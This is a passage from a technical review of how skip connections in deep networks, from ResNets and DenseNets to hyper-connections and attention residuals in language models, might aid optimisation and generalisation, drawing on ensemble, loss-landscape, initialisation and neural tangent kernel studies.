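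Suppose three layers have complexities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and ρ = 0.5. A classifier that uses only the third layer has a complexity term of 8 × 0.04 = 0.32. A classifier that puts half its weight on the first layer and a quarter on each of the others has a complexity term of 8 × 0.02 = 0.16. The bound improves only if the early features still classify the training examples by a good margin, because otherwise the bound's first term grows.

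This supports the intuition but does not prove that DenseNets generalise better, for several reasons:

- The advantage depends on where the classifier puts its weight. In both of Huang and colleagues' weight maps, the classifier leaned towards features from the last layers.
- A DenseNet's classifier reads only the last block directly. Features from earlier blocks reach it through transition layers that mix and compress them.
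- Dense connections between hidden layers can loosen the bound. Cortes and colleagues bound the complexity of layer k by a sum with one term for every earlier layer it reads. A plain layer contributes one term and a densely connected layer many, if the limits on the existing weights stay the same.

The last point suggests testing a block that keeps the connections into its end but drops those between its middle layers. According to 嵌入式视觉, a later design called VoVNet does this. On CIFAR-10 it came close to a dense block's accuracy with far less computation, which suggests that many of the middle connections are redundant. But similar accuracy does not show that the two designs overfit equally.

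Huang and colleagues noted a similarity between DenseNets and stochastic depth, an explicit regulariser that randomly skips whole residual branches during training. When training skips every branch between two layers, those layers are temporarily connected directly, as they always are in a DenseNet. Without data augmentation, stochastic depth cut the 110-layer ResNet's error from 13.63% to 11.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.74% to 37.80% on CIFAR-100. The analogy is loose because a DenseNet's connections are fixed, while stochastic depth also adds noise, which may be what reduces overfitting.

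### Learned connections in language models

Language models have recently returned to the idea of connecting many layers, usually without concatenation, which would make the hidden state wider at every layer. Hyper-connections are one example. If the rows of a matrix X hold their N parallel copies of the residual sum, called streams, a layer f updates them by

Xₗ = H_res Xₗ₋₁ + H_post f(H_pre Xₗ₋₁).

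H_pre combines the streams into one input for the layer, H_post distributes the layer's output among the streams, and H_res, an N×N matrix, mixes the streams with one another. With one stream and all three set to 1, this is the ordinary residual block x + f(x). *Depth Memory* (2026) treats the streams as a memory that each layer reads and writes. Unlike a DenseNet, this memory has a fixed size and does not keep each earlier output separately.

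Mixing the streams freely can destabilise training. If H_res stretched a signal by 10% at every layer, the signal would be about 300 times larger after 60 layers. DeepSeek's manifold-constrained version requires the entries of H_res to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1, so mixing cannot change the total across streams. According to *xHC* (2026), hyper-connections bring significant gains in pre-training (the main stage of training, on large amounts of text), and the constraint makes them stable enough for large models with four streams.

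The constrained networks may make little use of their freedom to mix streams. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that the trained mixing matrices were close to the identity, so each stream passes from layer to layer almost unmixed, much as in an ordinary residual network. The streams can still carry different information. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) disabled and restored streams in a trained model and found that some were redundant and others complementary. Both results describe what the networks learned, not how well they generalise.

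Attention residuals, introduced by the team behind the Kimi language models, are closer to dense connections. In a residual network, layer 30 receives layer 3's output only as part of a running sum. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes these early features as present but not individually accessible. Attention residuals replace the sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs, which keeps the hidden state the same width. Each layer computes its own weights with a learned query. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes a form that needs fewer computing resources. It adds outputs normally within groups of eight layers and applies the weighting between groups.

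Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that the attention weights in deeper layers became nearly uniform, with the largest only about 0.2, because the states being averaged were so similar. Applying attention to the change each layer makes instead raised the largest weight to about 0.6. In models with 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters, this lowered validation perplexity by 1.7–8.2% compared with both standard and attention residuals.

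Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so these gains are on unseen data. They could come from a better fit to the training data or from a smaller generalisation gap, and validation perplexity alone cannot show which. A better fit seems more likely, as with other differences in quality between language models.

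## By what mechanisms might skip connections regularise a network?

A network can train easily and still overfit, so explaining why skip connections make training easier does not by itself explain regularisation. Of the six main mechanisms researchers have proposed, short paths and better-correlated gradients mostly explain optimisation, while smoother loss surfaces might explain both optimisation and generalisation. The other three are initialisation near the identity, stability against noise in the weights, and a preference for simple functions. Each could change which solution training reaches, as a regulariser must.

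### Many short paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, described a residual network as a collection of paths of different lengths. Let y₀ be the input to three residual blocks with branches f₁, f₂ and f₃. Substituting each block's output into the next gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

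At each block the signal can go through the branch or around it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. If the branches are linear, with fᵢ(x) = Aᵢx, the paths separate completely:

y₃ = (I + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₂A₁ + A₃A₁ + A₃A₂ + A₃A₂A₁)y₀.

Of the eight paths through three residual blocks, one skips every branch, three go through one branch, three go through two, and one goes through all three. A plain network has only the last path. When the branches are nonlinear, the output is no longer a sum with one term per path, because f₃(a + b) generally differs from f₃(a) + f₃(b). The gradient still splits into eight terms, since the chain rule multiplies three matrices of the form I + Jᵢ, where Jᵢ is the derivative of branch i.

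To see whether the paths depend on one another, Veit and colleagues deleted parts of networks after training them on CIFAR-10. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer plain network reduced its accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, deleting one branch made no noticeable difference, except at the blocks that downsample. Deleting more branches, or swapping blocks, raised the error gradually. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separate models, also degrades gradually as it loses members. Deleting ten blocks still raised the ResNet's error from about 6% to around 20%.

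They then asked which paths matter in training. The 2⁵⁴ paths average 27 blocks in length, and over 95% pass through 19 to 35 blocks. But the gradient that reaches the input along a single path shrinks roughly exponentially with the path's length. They multiplied the number of paths of each length by the typical gradient at that length and found that almost all of the gradient comes from paths 5 to 17 blocks long, which make up 0.45% of the total. Deleting blocks removes a smaller share of these short paths than of the longer ones. With ten of the 54 blocks deleted, 34% of the 5-block paths survive, compared with 10% of the 10-block paths and 0.04% of the 27-block paths.

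As a check, Veit and colleagues trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which kept its paths short. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that training does not need the long paths. However, dropping blocks at random also regularises, so its benefit could have hidden some harm from losing the long paths. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) avoided this problem by comparing a 110-layer ResNet with a 14-layer network that had the same number of weights and ten parallel branches in each block. The 14-layer network had a test error of 6.42%, against 6.61% for the ResNet. An 8-layer version with 23 branches per block did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth still helped.

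These results explain how gradients reach the early layers of a deep network, but they are much weaker evidence for regularisation. Averaging helps an ensemble because its members make different mistakes, whereas the paths of a ResNet share weights and train together. Veit and colleagues acknowledged that ResNets are not strict ensembles. These experiments also did not measure whether having more paths narrows the generalisation gap. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) argues that the mix of paths that matter changes during training, mainly through the learned scale in batch normalisation, and presents this as a reason why deep ResNets are easy to train.

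### Stochastic depth

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, turned the same structure into an explicit regulariser. In each training batch, block l computes

xₗ = ReLU(xₗ₋₁ + bₗ·fₗ(xₗ₋₁)),

where bₗ is 1 with probability pₗ and 0 otherwise. When bₗ is 0, the block just copies its input. The probability falls steadily from 1 at the input to 0.5 at the last block, so a 54-block network trains with about 40 active blocks on average. At test time every block is active, and each branch's output is multiplied by pₗ to match its average contribution in training. The method needs skip connections, because removing a layer from a plain network would cut the only path.

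The table compares percentage test errors (validation errors for ImageNet) for ResNets trained with and without stochastic depth. The CIFAR results use data augmentation.

| Dataset | Layers | All blocks active | Stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 110 | 6.41 | 5.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,202 | 6.67 | 4.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 110 | 27.22 | 24.98 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 152 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| ImageNet, 120 epochs | 152 | 21.78 | 21.98 |

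Stochastic depth gives the largest relative reduction in error (26%) in the 1,202-layer network, which overfits without it. It gives no improvement on ImageNet, where Huang and colleagues suspected that even 152 layers might be too few for the task. A regulariser should produce this pattern. However, they also found larger gradients in the first layers with stochastic depth, so easier optimisation may account for some of the improvement.

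The success of stochastic depth is evidence against the idea that an ordinary ResNet already gets the full benefit of an ensemble. If it did, sampling its paths at random should add little. Stochastic depth also doesn't seem to work by making the blocks more independent, since Veit and colleagues found that it made networks only slightly more resistant to having a block removed.

### Gradients that agree between examples

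Gradient descent works best when similar inputs require similar changes to the weights. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that this similarity is lost in deep plain networks. They fed a grid of 256 closely spaced numbers to untrained networks and plotted the derivative of the output at each number. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. The plot for a 50-layer ResNet was between these two.

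Their theorem assumes that each input makes half of the ReLUs in a layer active (positive) and that a quarter are active for both of any two inputs. In a plain network with L layers, (1/2)ᴸ of the paths are active for one input and (1/4)ᴸ are active for both. The correlation between the two inputs' gradients is the ratio of the second share to the first, (1/2)ᴸ. A residual block also has a skip path, which carries the gradient unchanged for both inputs. The skip path and the branch each contribute 1 to the variance, but the branch contributes only ½ to the covariance, so each block multiplies the correlation by 1.5/2 = ¾. After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001 in the plain network and 0.056 in the residual one.

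The skip connection alone does not solve the problem, because the residual network's correlation still falls exponentially with depth. With batch normalisation and a branch scale β, the correlation falls more slowly, as 1/(β√L), where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1, while the plain network's is indistinguishable from zero.

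The assumption about shared ReLUs holds on average in networks with batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, two inputs share more active ReLUs as depth increases, which fits the earlier finding that deep plain networks give nearly the same output for every image. Plain networks can therefore fail because their representations become too similar or, with batch normalisation, because their gradients become too different.

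To test whether shattering hinders training, Balduzzi and colleagues initialised plain networks in a way that avoids it. They used layers that output both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and set the initial weights on these outputs to W and −W. Since W·ReLU(x) − W·ReLU(−x) = Wx, the untrained network is linear, and its gradients are the same for every input. On CIFAR-10, plain networks of up to 198 layers initialised this way did about as well as ResNets. At 198 layers, the ordinary plain ReLU network did worse than a linear model.

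This supports shattering as a cause of poor training, and it shows that a network can avoid the problem without skip connections. The theory covers only untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training but left its effect during training as an open question. The connection to generalisation is speculative. If two images have correlated gradients, fitting one also changes the output for the other in a related way. The kernel theory of wide networks is about this kind of similarity.

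### Smoother loss surfaces

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, plotted the training loss around trained networks. From the final weights θ*, they chose two random directions δ and η and plotted

f(a, b) = J(θ* + aδ + bη),

where J is the loss. The scale of the directions matters. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but a step of fixed size now has a very different effect. They therefore rescaled each filter in the random directions to the same length as the corresponding filter in the network.

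With 20 layers, the plotted loss surfaces of networks with and without skip connections looked much alike. At 56 and 110 layers, the networks without skip connections had rugged surfaces, with large regions where the gradient did not point towards the minimum. The ResNets' surfaces stayed smooth, as did a DenseNet's. Li and colleagues also argued that the smooth region around a ResNet's minimum is wide enough to contain typical starting weights, so training may never reach the rugged part. This argument is about optimisation, but they also linked flatness to generalisation, because the flatter minima had lower test error.

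Their training and test errors on CIFAR-10, in per cent, help to separate the two claims.

| Layers | Skip connections | Starting learning rate | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | yes | 0.1 | 0.29 | 7.37 |
| 20 | no | 0.1 | 0.56 | 8.18 |
| 56 | yes | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.89 |
| 56 | no | 0.1 | 6.49 | 13.31 |
| 56 | no | 0.01 | 0.70 | 10.83 |
| 110 | yes | 0.1 | 0.04 | 5.79 |
| 110 | no | 0.01 | 8.73 | 16.44 |

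At 110 layers, the plain network fits the training data much worse than the ResNet, so its higher test error is weak evidence about regularisation. The 56-layer plain network trained at the lower learning rate is a better comparison, because its training error is only 0.65 points above the ResNet's but its test error is 4.9 points higher. This is some of the best evidence that skip connections improve generalisation at nearly equal training error. However, the two networks used different learning rates, and a low learning rate may itself lead to worse solutions. Separating the two effects would require a ResNet trained at a learning rate of 0.01.

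The plots show only two of the 1.7 million directions in a 110-layer ResNet. The curvature in such a plot is a weighted average of the curvatures of the full surface, so four curvatures of 10, 10, 10 and −1 could look like a smooth bowl. If a plot looks rugged, the full surface is rugged too, but a smooth plot can hide ruggedness. Li and colleagues checked for this by computing the most negative and most positive curvatures at each point of their plots. For the DenseNet, the negative ones were less than 1% of the size of the positive ones over a large region, so the smooth appearance was mostly accurate.

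The evidence that flatness leads to good generalisation is weaker. Without the rescaling, turning on weight decay reversed which of two minima looked flatter. Li and colleagues justify the rescaling partly on the grounds that it makes flatness track test error, so this correlation is not independent evidence that flatness causes good generalisation.

### A start near the identity

Skip connections can make an untrained network nearly copy its input, but only if the branches' outputs are small relative to the skip path. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, showed that batch normalisation makes them small. With standard starting weights and no normalisation, each branch's output has the same variance as its input, so the variance doubles at every block and the branch contributes as much variance as the skip path.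 With batch normalisation inside the branch, the branch's output has a variance of about 1 whatever the size of its input. If the input to the first block has variance 1, the skip path then has a variance of about l at block l, and the branch supplies only about 1/(l + 1) of the output's variance, which is 2% at block 50.

If this is what makes deep ResNets trainable, shrinking the branches directly should work too. De and Smith removed batch normalisation and multiplied each branch by a learned number α that starts at zero, a method they called SkipInit. On CIFAR-10, a 1,000-layer network trained this way reached 94.3% test accuracy, against 94.6% with batch normalisation. When α started at 1, training failed at 100 layers. They also tried dividing each block's output by √2, which stops the variance from growing but leaves the branch as large as the skip path. That network reached 88.9%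 at 100 layers, and training failed at 1,000.

The CIFAR-100 results separate training from generalisation. Each cell gives the test accuracy in per cent, followed by the training loss in brackets.

| Layers | Batch normalisation | SkipInit | SkipInit, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.6 (0.078) | 69.3 (0.052) | 63.5 (0.122) |
| 100 | 77.2 (0.002) | 74.3 (0.002) | 66.0 (0.004) |
| 1,000 | 78.0 (0.001) | 74.7 (0.001) | 67.9 (0.002) |

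At 1,000 layers all three networks have the same skip connections and fit the training data almost perfectly, but their test accuracies differ by up to 10 points. De and Smith chose the learning rate separately for accuracy and for loss, so the two numbers in a cell can come from different runs. Batch normalisation and weight decay clearly regularise, and initialising near the identity does not replace them. The table includes no plain networks, so it can't show whether the skip connections add a smaller regularising effect of their own.

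De and Smith attributed part of batch normalisation's benefit to the noise in each channel's mean and variance when they are estimated from small batches. In a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10, test accuracy peaked at a batch size of about 64, although training loss kept falling with larger batches. Adding dropout to SkipInit recovered this benefit and beat batch normalisation when batches were very small.

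Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) had reached a similar method by a different argument in *Fixup Initialization*. A gradient step changes all L branches at once, and these changes push the output in similar directions, so each branch should contribute only 1/L of the total change. In a branch F = a₂a₁x with a₂ = 0, one step of size η changes a₂ by −ηg·a₁x, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to F, and so changes F by −ηg(a₁x)². Starting a₁ at 1/√L makes this change proportional to 1/L. Fixup applies this scaling, initialises the last layer of each branch to zero, and adds a few scalar multipliers and biases.

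Fixup matched batch normalisation after one epoch on CIFAR-10, even with 10,000 layers, but it overfitted on ImageNet. There, a 50-layer ResNet had a significantly lower training error with Fixup than with batch normalisation, but a higher test error (27.6% against 23.6%). Adding Mixup, an explicit regulariser that trains on blends of two images, reduced the test error to 24.0% with Fixup and 23.3% with batch normalisation. De and Smith later measured a smaller gap for the same design (25.6% against 24.4%), with learning rates tuned on the validation set.

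So a residual network that starts near the identity can overfit badly. The initialisation could still steer training to a different solution, as in the 2×2 example. De and Smith's comparison at 16 layers tests this, because at that depth they could train networks with α = 1 as well as α = 0. On CIFAR-10 both reached a training loss of 0.004, and the network with α = 0, which starts nearer the identity, was only slightly more accurate (93.3% against 93.0%). On CIFAR-100 it was 3.7 points more accurate, but its training loss was also lower (0.052 against 0.089), so better fitting may explain the difference.

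### Stability against noise in the weights

If each block contains just one convolution and no batch normalisation, the skip connection can be merged into the convolution's weights. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* does this by adding 1 to the entry of each filter that passes a channel straight through, which gives a plain network that computes the same function as the ResNet. The two networks remain equivalent throughout training, apart from rounding errors, if the plain network starts from the converted weights and its weight decay pulls those entries towards 1 instead of 0.

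In these simplified networks, as in the 2×2 example, a skip connection changes only where training starts and the point towards which weight decay pulls the weights. Both networks have the same loss surface, apart from a shift. At least in this simple case, plots like Li and colleagues', with a smooth surface for the ResNet and a rugged one for the plain network, would show two regions of a single surface. The equivalence does not carry over directly to branches with several layers.

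The two networks start with very different weights. With 16 channels and 3×3 filters, the plain network's initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.118. The converted ResNet's have a standard deviation of 0.007, except for the pass-through entries, which are close to 1. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, those entries were still around 0.9, while very few weights in the ordinary plain network exceeded 0.7. Test error at 20 layers was 11.3% for the ResNet and 12.6% for the plain network, and at 44 layers it was 11.8% and 22.1%. The plain networks also had higher training losses, but the paper reports that the ResNets had lower test errors even at equal training loss.

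The proposed explanation is that a residual network's output changes less when its weights are disturbed. An earlier theorem by Arora and colleagues (2018) links this stability to generalisation, because a stable network can be compressed into one with fewer parameters. The paper measures the stability of a layer with weight matrix A and input x by its cushion,

μ = ‖Ax‖ / (‖A‖_F ‖x‖),

where ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A larger cushion means more stability. In networks of 20 and 32 layers, the ResNet had the larger cushions in all but two layers.

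This advantage depends on how the cushion is measured. For the ResNets, the paper subtracted 1 from the pass-through entries before computing ‖A‖_F, on the grounds that the norm should reflect only changes to the weights. An untrained fully connected layer with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and random weights has a cushion of about 1/√64 = 0.125. For a residual layer A = I + V with a very small V, ‖Ax‖ is about ‖x‖ and ‖A‖_F is about 8, so the cushion is also about 0.125. If the norm includes only V, and ‖V‖_F is 0.8, the cushion becomes 1.25. The ResNet's advantage at the start therefore comes from leaving the identity out of the norm. That is reasonable if the noise is proportional to the learned weights, since a real skip connection has no weights to disturb, but it departs from the cushion's definition.

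A second measurement used a standard 20-layer ResNet with batch normalisation. Its middle block had a stability score of 0.20, compared with 0.00000027 for the matching plain block. The scores differ by a factor of about 700,000, but test errors at that depth differ by only about one point, so the score is at best a rough guide to generalisation.

### Simple functions before any training

A network might generalise well because most of its possible weight settings give simple functions. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this on untrained networks in *Neural Redshift*. They gave small fully connected networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of two-dimensional inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. One of their three measures is the average frequency of the waves that make up a function, weighted by the strength of each wave. A function with strength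 3 at frequency 1 and strength 1 at frequency 5 scores (3×1 + 1×5)/4 = 2. Smoother functions score lower. The other two measures, based on polynomials and on how well the outputs compress, closely agreed with it.

With activations such as tanh, complexity rose sharply with depth and with the size of the weights. Adding a skip connection around each nonlinearity reduced it to some of the lowest levels for every activation, regardless of depth. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the skip path bypassing the stack of nonlinearities that would otherwise build up complexity. The networks were untrained, so this preference for low complexity comes from the architecture and could affect which solution any training method finds.

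Plain ReLU networks were already simple at every depth and weight size, and ResNets for images normally use ReLU, so this mechanism can explain little of their advantage over plain networks. It might matter more where other parts of the network add complexity. For example, multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity even with ReLU.

The score also doesn't measure how much the output varies, because doubling the strength of every wave leaves it unchanged. A deep plain network that gives almost the same answer for every input can therefore look as simple as a useful ResNet. Teney and colleagues report a strong correlation between a network's complexity before and after training, but gradient descent can still find complex functions that random weights almost never produce. A bias towards simple functions helps only when the target is simple. The same study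 found that architectures biased towards more complex functions can generalise better on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where the answer changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

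## Does the theory of very wide networks explain why residual networks generalise?

Balduzzi and colleagues compared the gradients that two inputs produce in an untrained network. The same comparison underlies a large body of theory about networks with extremely wide layers. Training in these networks is simple enough to describe with a formula, so theorists can work out which of the many functions that fit the data a plain or residual network would learn.

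### Why a very wide network trains like kernel regression

Let f(x) be a network's output for an input x, taken to be a single number, and let ∇f(x) be its gradient with respect to all the weights. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, is

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

It measures how much a small training step on x′ also changes the output for x. If gradient flow minimises the squared loss ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², the chain rule gives

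df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Each training example therefore pushes f(x) in the direction that reduces that example's own error, with a strength set by the kernel. In the 2×2 example at the start, the kernel for each output is x · x′. This is zero between (1,0) and (0,1), so fitting the first input never changed the model's answer for the second.

The kernel normally changes during training, because the gradients depend on the weights. In a very wide network it barely changes, because so many weights contribute to the output that each one needs to move very little. Tirer, Bruna and Giryes (2020), in *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks*, proved this for residual networks with smooth activations. They showed that the total distance the weights move stays below a limit that does not depend on the width m, and that the change in the kernel shrinks in proportion to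 1/√m.

When the kernel is constant, the equation above is linear and has an exact solution. If the network outputs zero before training, it ends at

f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ), with β = M⁻¹y,

where M is the table of kernel values between training inputs and y is the list of labels. This is kernel regression. Suppose two training inputs have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, and their labels are 1 and −1. Then β = (2, −2), and a new input with kernel values of 0.8 and 0.4 gets the prediction 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

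The kernel depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights. In this regime, we can compare a plain network with a residual one by comparing the formulas for their kernels.

### The two kernels, layer by layer

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?*, made that comparison for fully connected ReLU networks. (This is a different Huang from the author of the DenseNet papers.) In both kinds of network the last layer stays fixed at its starting weights, and in the residual network the first layer does too. All inputs have length 1, and u = x · x′ is their similarity. The formulas use the map C(c) from the discussion of deep plain networks, which gives the similarity of two inputs after one more ReLU layer, and its derivative,

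D(c) = 1 − arccos(c)/π.

D is the chance that a ReLU active for one input is also active for the other. It is 1 for identical inputs and ½ for perpendicular ones.

In the plain network, the similarity starts at c₀ = u and follows cₗ = C(cₗ₋₁). The kernel starts at Θ₀ = 0 and follows

Θₗ = D(cₗ₋₁)·(Θₗ₋₁ + cₗ₋₁).

Each layer adds the similarity c of its own inputs to the kernel, then multiplies the total by D, because the gradients of two inputs overlap only through ReLUs that are active for both. For identical inputs, every c and D is 1, so the kernel of an L-layer network equals L. Huang and colleagues divide it by L to keep it finite as L grows.

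A block of the residual network computes

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + (α/√m)·Vₗ σ(√(2/m)·Wₗxₗ₋₁),

where α is the branch scale and the weights in Vₗ and Wₗ start as random numbers with variance 1. The similarity now moves only part of the way towards C:

cₗ = [cₗ₋₁ + α²C(cₗ₋₁)] / (1 + α²).

The kernel is a sum over blocks,

Θ_L = α² Σₗ Bₗ₊₁·(1 + α²)ˡ⁻¹·[C(cₗ₋₁) + cₗ₋₁D(cₗ₋₁)].

The C term comes from training Vₗ and the cD term from training Wₗ. The factor B comes from backpropagating the gradient from the output. It is 1 after the last block, and Bₗ = Bₗ₊₁·(1 + α²D(cₗ₋₁)). In the brackets, the 1 comes from the skip path and the α²D term from the branch.

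The extra matrix Vₗ keeps these formulas short. Tirer and colleagues explain that without it, the branch's output correlates with the signal on the skip path, and the kernel has no closed form even for ReLU. The random signs in Vₗ make the cross terms average to zero. Including Vₗ departs little from practice, since the branches W₂σ(W₁x) in He and colleagues' ResNets also end in a weight matrix. Leaving out batch normalisation and the ReLU after the addition is a bigger departure.

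### Infinite depth without skip connections

Huang and colleagues proved that as the depth L grows, the plain kernel divided by L tends to 1/4 for any two distinct inputs, while for identical inputs it stays at 1.

The proof also shows where the 1/4 comes from. Deep in the network all similarities approach 1, and D at layer l is about 1 − 3/l. Multiplying the values of D from layer l to layer L gives about (l/L)³. The kernel is the average of this product over all layers l, which tends to the integral of s³ from 0 to 1, or 1/4, as L grows.

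Kernel regression with such a kernel fails in an unusual way. Take n distinct training inputs whose labels sum to zero. The table M has 1 on the diagonal and 1/4 everywhere else, so entry i of My is

yᵢ + ¼(sum of the other labels) = yᵢ − ¼yᵢ = ¾yᵢ.

Hence My = ¾y. With a small ridge penalty λ, which stabilises the calculation, the coefficients are

β = (M + λI)⁻¹y = y/(¾ + λ).

At a training input the prediction is ¾yⱼ/(¾ + λ), which is almost exactly yⱼ. At any new input, every kernel value is ¼, so the prediction is ¼Σᵢβᵢ = 0. If the labels sum to S instead of zero, the prediction at every new input (with λ = 0) is S/(n + 3), which is close to the average label.

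### Infinite depth with skip connections

With branch scale α = 1/L, each block changes the similarity by at most about 1/L², so all L blocks change it by at most about 1/L. After 100 such blocks, two perpendicular inputs have a similarity of about 0.003, whereas 50 plain layers raise it to 0.99. With α = 1/√L, the similarity after 100 blocks is about 0.25.

When the similarity hardly moves, every block contributes the same term to the kernel. Divided by its value for identical inputs, the kernel tends to

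½[C(u) + u·D(u)],

which is the kernel of a residual network with a single block. The table compares the two infinite-depth limits.

| Similarity of the inputs, u | Plain | Residual, α = 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The residual kernel still distinguishes similar inputs from dissimilar ones, so kernel regression can learn something from it.

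Huang and colleagues tested this on two-class problems, distinguishing 0 from 8 in MNIST and airplanes from ships in CIFAR-10. They ran kernel regression with 200 or 2,000 training images and kernels of up to 2,000 layers, and repeated each run 20 times. Training error was zero in every case. The plain kernel's test accuracy fell as depth grew, and with 200 training images it was no better than chance once the kernel had about 1,000 layers. Both residual kernels (α = 1/L and α = 1/√L) were insensitive to depth.

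Training error is equal throughout, so the difference in test accuracy counts as regularisation in the strict sense. The experiments on trained networks could not establish this as clearly. But the residual kernel does better because it avoids a failure that occurs at extreme depth, and a shallow plain kernel avoids that failure too. Greater depth helped the residual kernels little. On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 images, the best depth was 2 blocks for α = 1/L and about 15 for α = 1/√L.

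### Are residual kernels smoother?

Tirer and colleagues compared the kernels at the same finite depth, with every layer trained, and found two kinds of evidence that the residual kernel leads to smoother functions.

The first is a bound on how steeply the trained network's output can change as its input changes. Apart from a shared factor, it is (1 + 9α)ᴸ for the residual network and 3ᴸ⁻¹ for the plain one. With 15 layers and α = 0.1, these are about 15,000 and 4.8 million. With α = 1, the residual network's figure rises to 10¹⁵, far above the plain network's. Yet in the experiments, the residual network with α = 1 gave somewhat smoother functions than the plain one. These worst-case bounds are therefore a poor guide to which network is smoother.

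The experiments are more convincing. Tirer and colleagues fitted curves through a few points on a circle and measured roughness by the size of the second derivative. With α = 0.1, the residual kernel's curves were clearly smoother than the plain kernel's, and going from 5 to 15 layers noticeably roughened only the plain kernel's curves. The pattern also held outside the kernel regime, in ordinary five-layer networks with 500 units per layer, trained with SGD or Adam and no explicit regularisation. They warn that the advantage may not exist with smooth activations, so it may be specific to ReLU. Fitting these curves is also a much simpler problem than classifying photographs.

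Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks*, disagreed with part of this account. Any reasonable function on a sphere is a sum of waves, and a kernel gives each wave frequency k a positive number λₖ, its eigenvalue. If aₖ is the amount of frequency k in a function (leaving out that several waves share each frequency), the function's cost is

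Σₖ aₖ²/λₖ.

Kernel regression without a ridge penalty picks, from the functions that fit the data, the one with the smallest norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Only functions that the kernel can represent exactly have a finite norm.

Belfer and colleagues proved that the residual kernel's eigenvalues shrink like k⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of input dimensions, and the plain kernel's eigenvalues shrink at the same rate. The two kernels therefore give finite norm to the same set of functions. So does the classical Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), which has no layers. All three kernels give equally smooth functions, as measured by the number of derivatives, and Belfer and colleagues point out that even Tirer and colleagues' smoothest curves are only piecewise smooth.

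The two results are compatible, because the same function can have a finite penalty under both kernels but a much smaller one under one of them. A wave with eigenvalue 0.1 has a penalty of 10, and with eigenvalue 0.01 it has a penalty of 100. A kernel that penalises high frequencies more will give smoother fits from the same set of functions. Similarly, in Gunasekar and colleagues' work on linear networks, two architectures could compute the same functions, but training led to different ones.

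### The branch scale matters more than the skip connection

Belfer and colleagues also measured how quickly each kernel falls when two identical inputs start to move apart. If t = 1 − u is small, the kernel is about

1 − s√t/(√2·π),

where the steepness s is L for a plain network with L hidden layers and (1 + α²L)/(1 + α²) for a residual one. With 100 layers the plain kernel's steepness is 100. The residual kernel's is about 50 with α = 1, 2 with α = 1/√L and 1 with α = 1/L.

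A steep kernel is spiky, meaning it treats nearly all pairs of inputs as equally unrelated unless they almost coincide. The kernel of an infinitely deep plain network is the extreme case. With the branch scale α = 1, as in He and colleagues' ResNets, the skip connection only halves the steepness, and the kernel still becomes spiky with depth. Shrinking α as the network gets deeper prevents this. Belfer and colleagues note the argument that small initial weights or normalisation have this effect in practice, which fits De and Smith's finding that batch normalisation makes the branches small relative to the skip path.

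They then ran kernel regression on full datasets. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Hidden layers | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, α = 1/√L | SVHN, plain | SVHN, α = 1/√L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.29 | 58.32 | 74.44 | 78.36 |
| 25 | 54.33 | 58.33 | 48.75 | 78.17 |
| 50 | 51.42 | 58.34 | 33.69 | 78.14 |
| 100 | 48.27 | 58.34 | 21.12 | 78.13 |

On small tabular datasets from the UCI collection, a common benchmark, the plain kernel's accuracy fell from 85.5% at 5 layers to 80.9% at 100. Accuracy also fell for the residual kernel with α = 1, from 86.0% to 79.9% (on the 63 of the 90 datasets where the calculation was stable). With α = 1/√L or 1/L, accuracy stayed around 85%.

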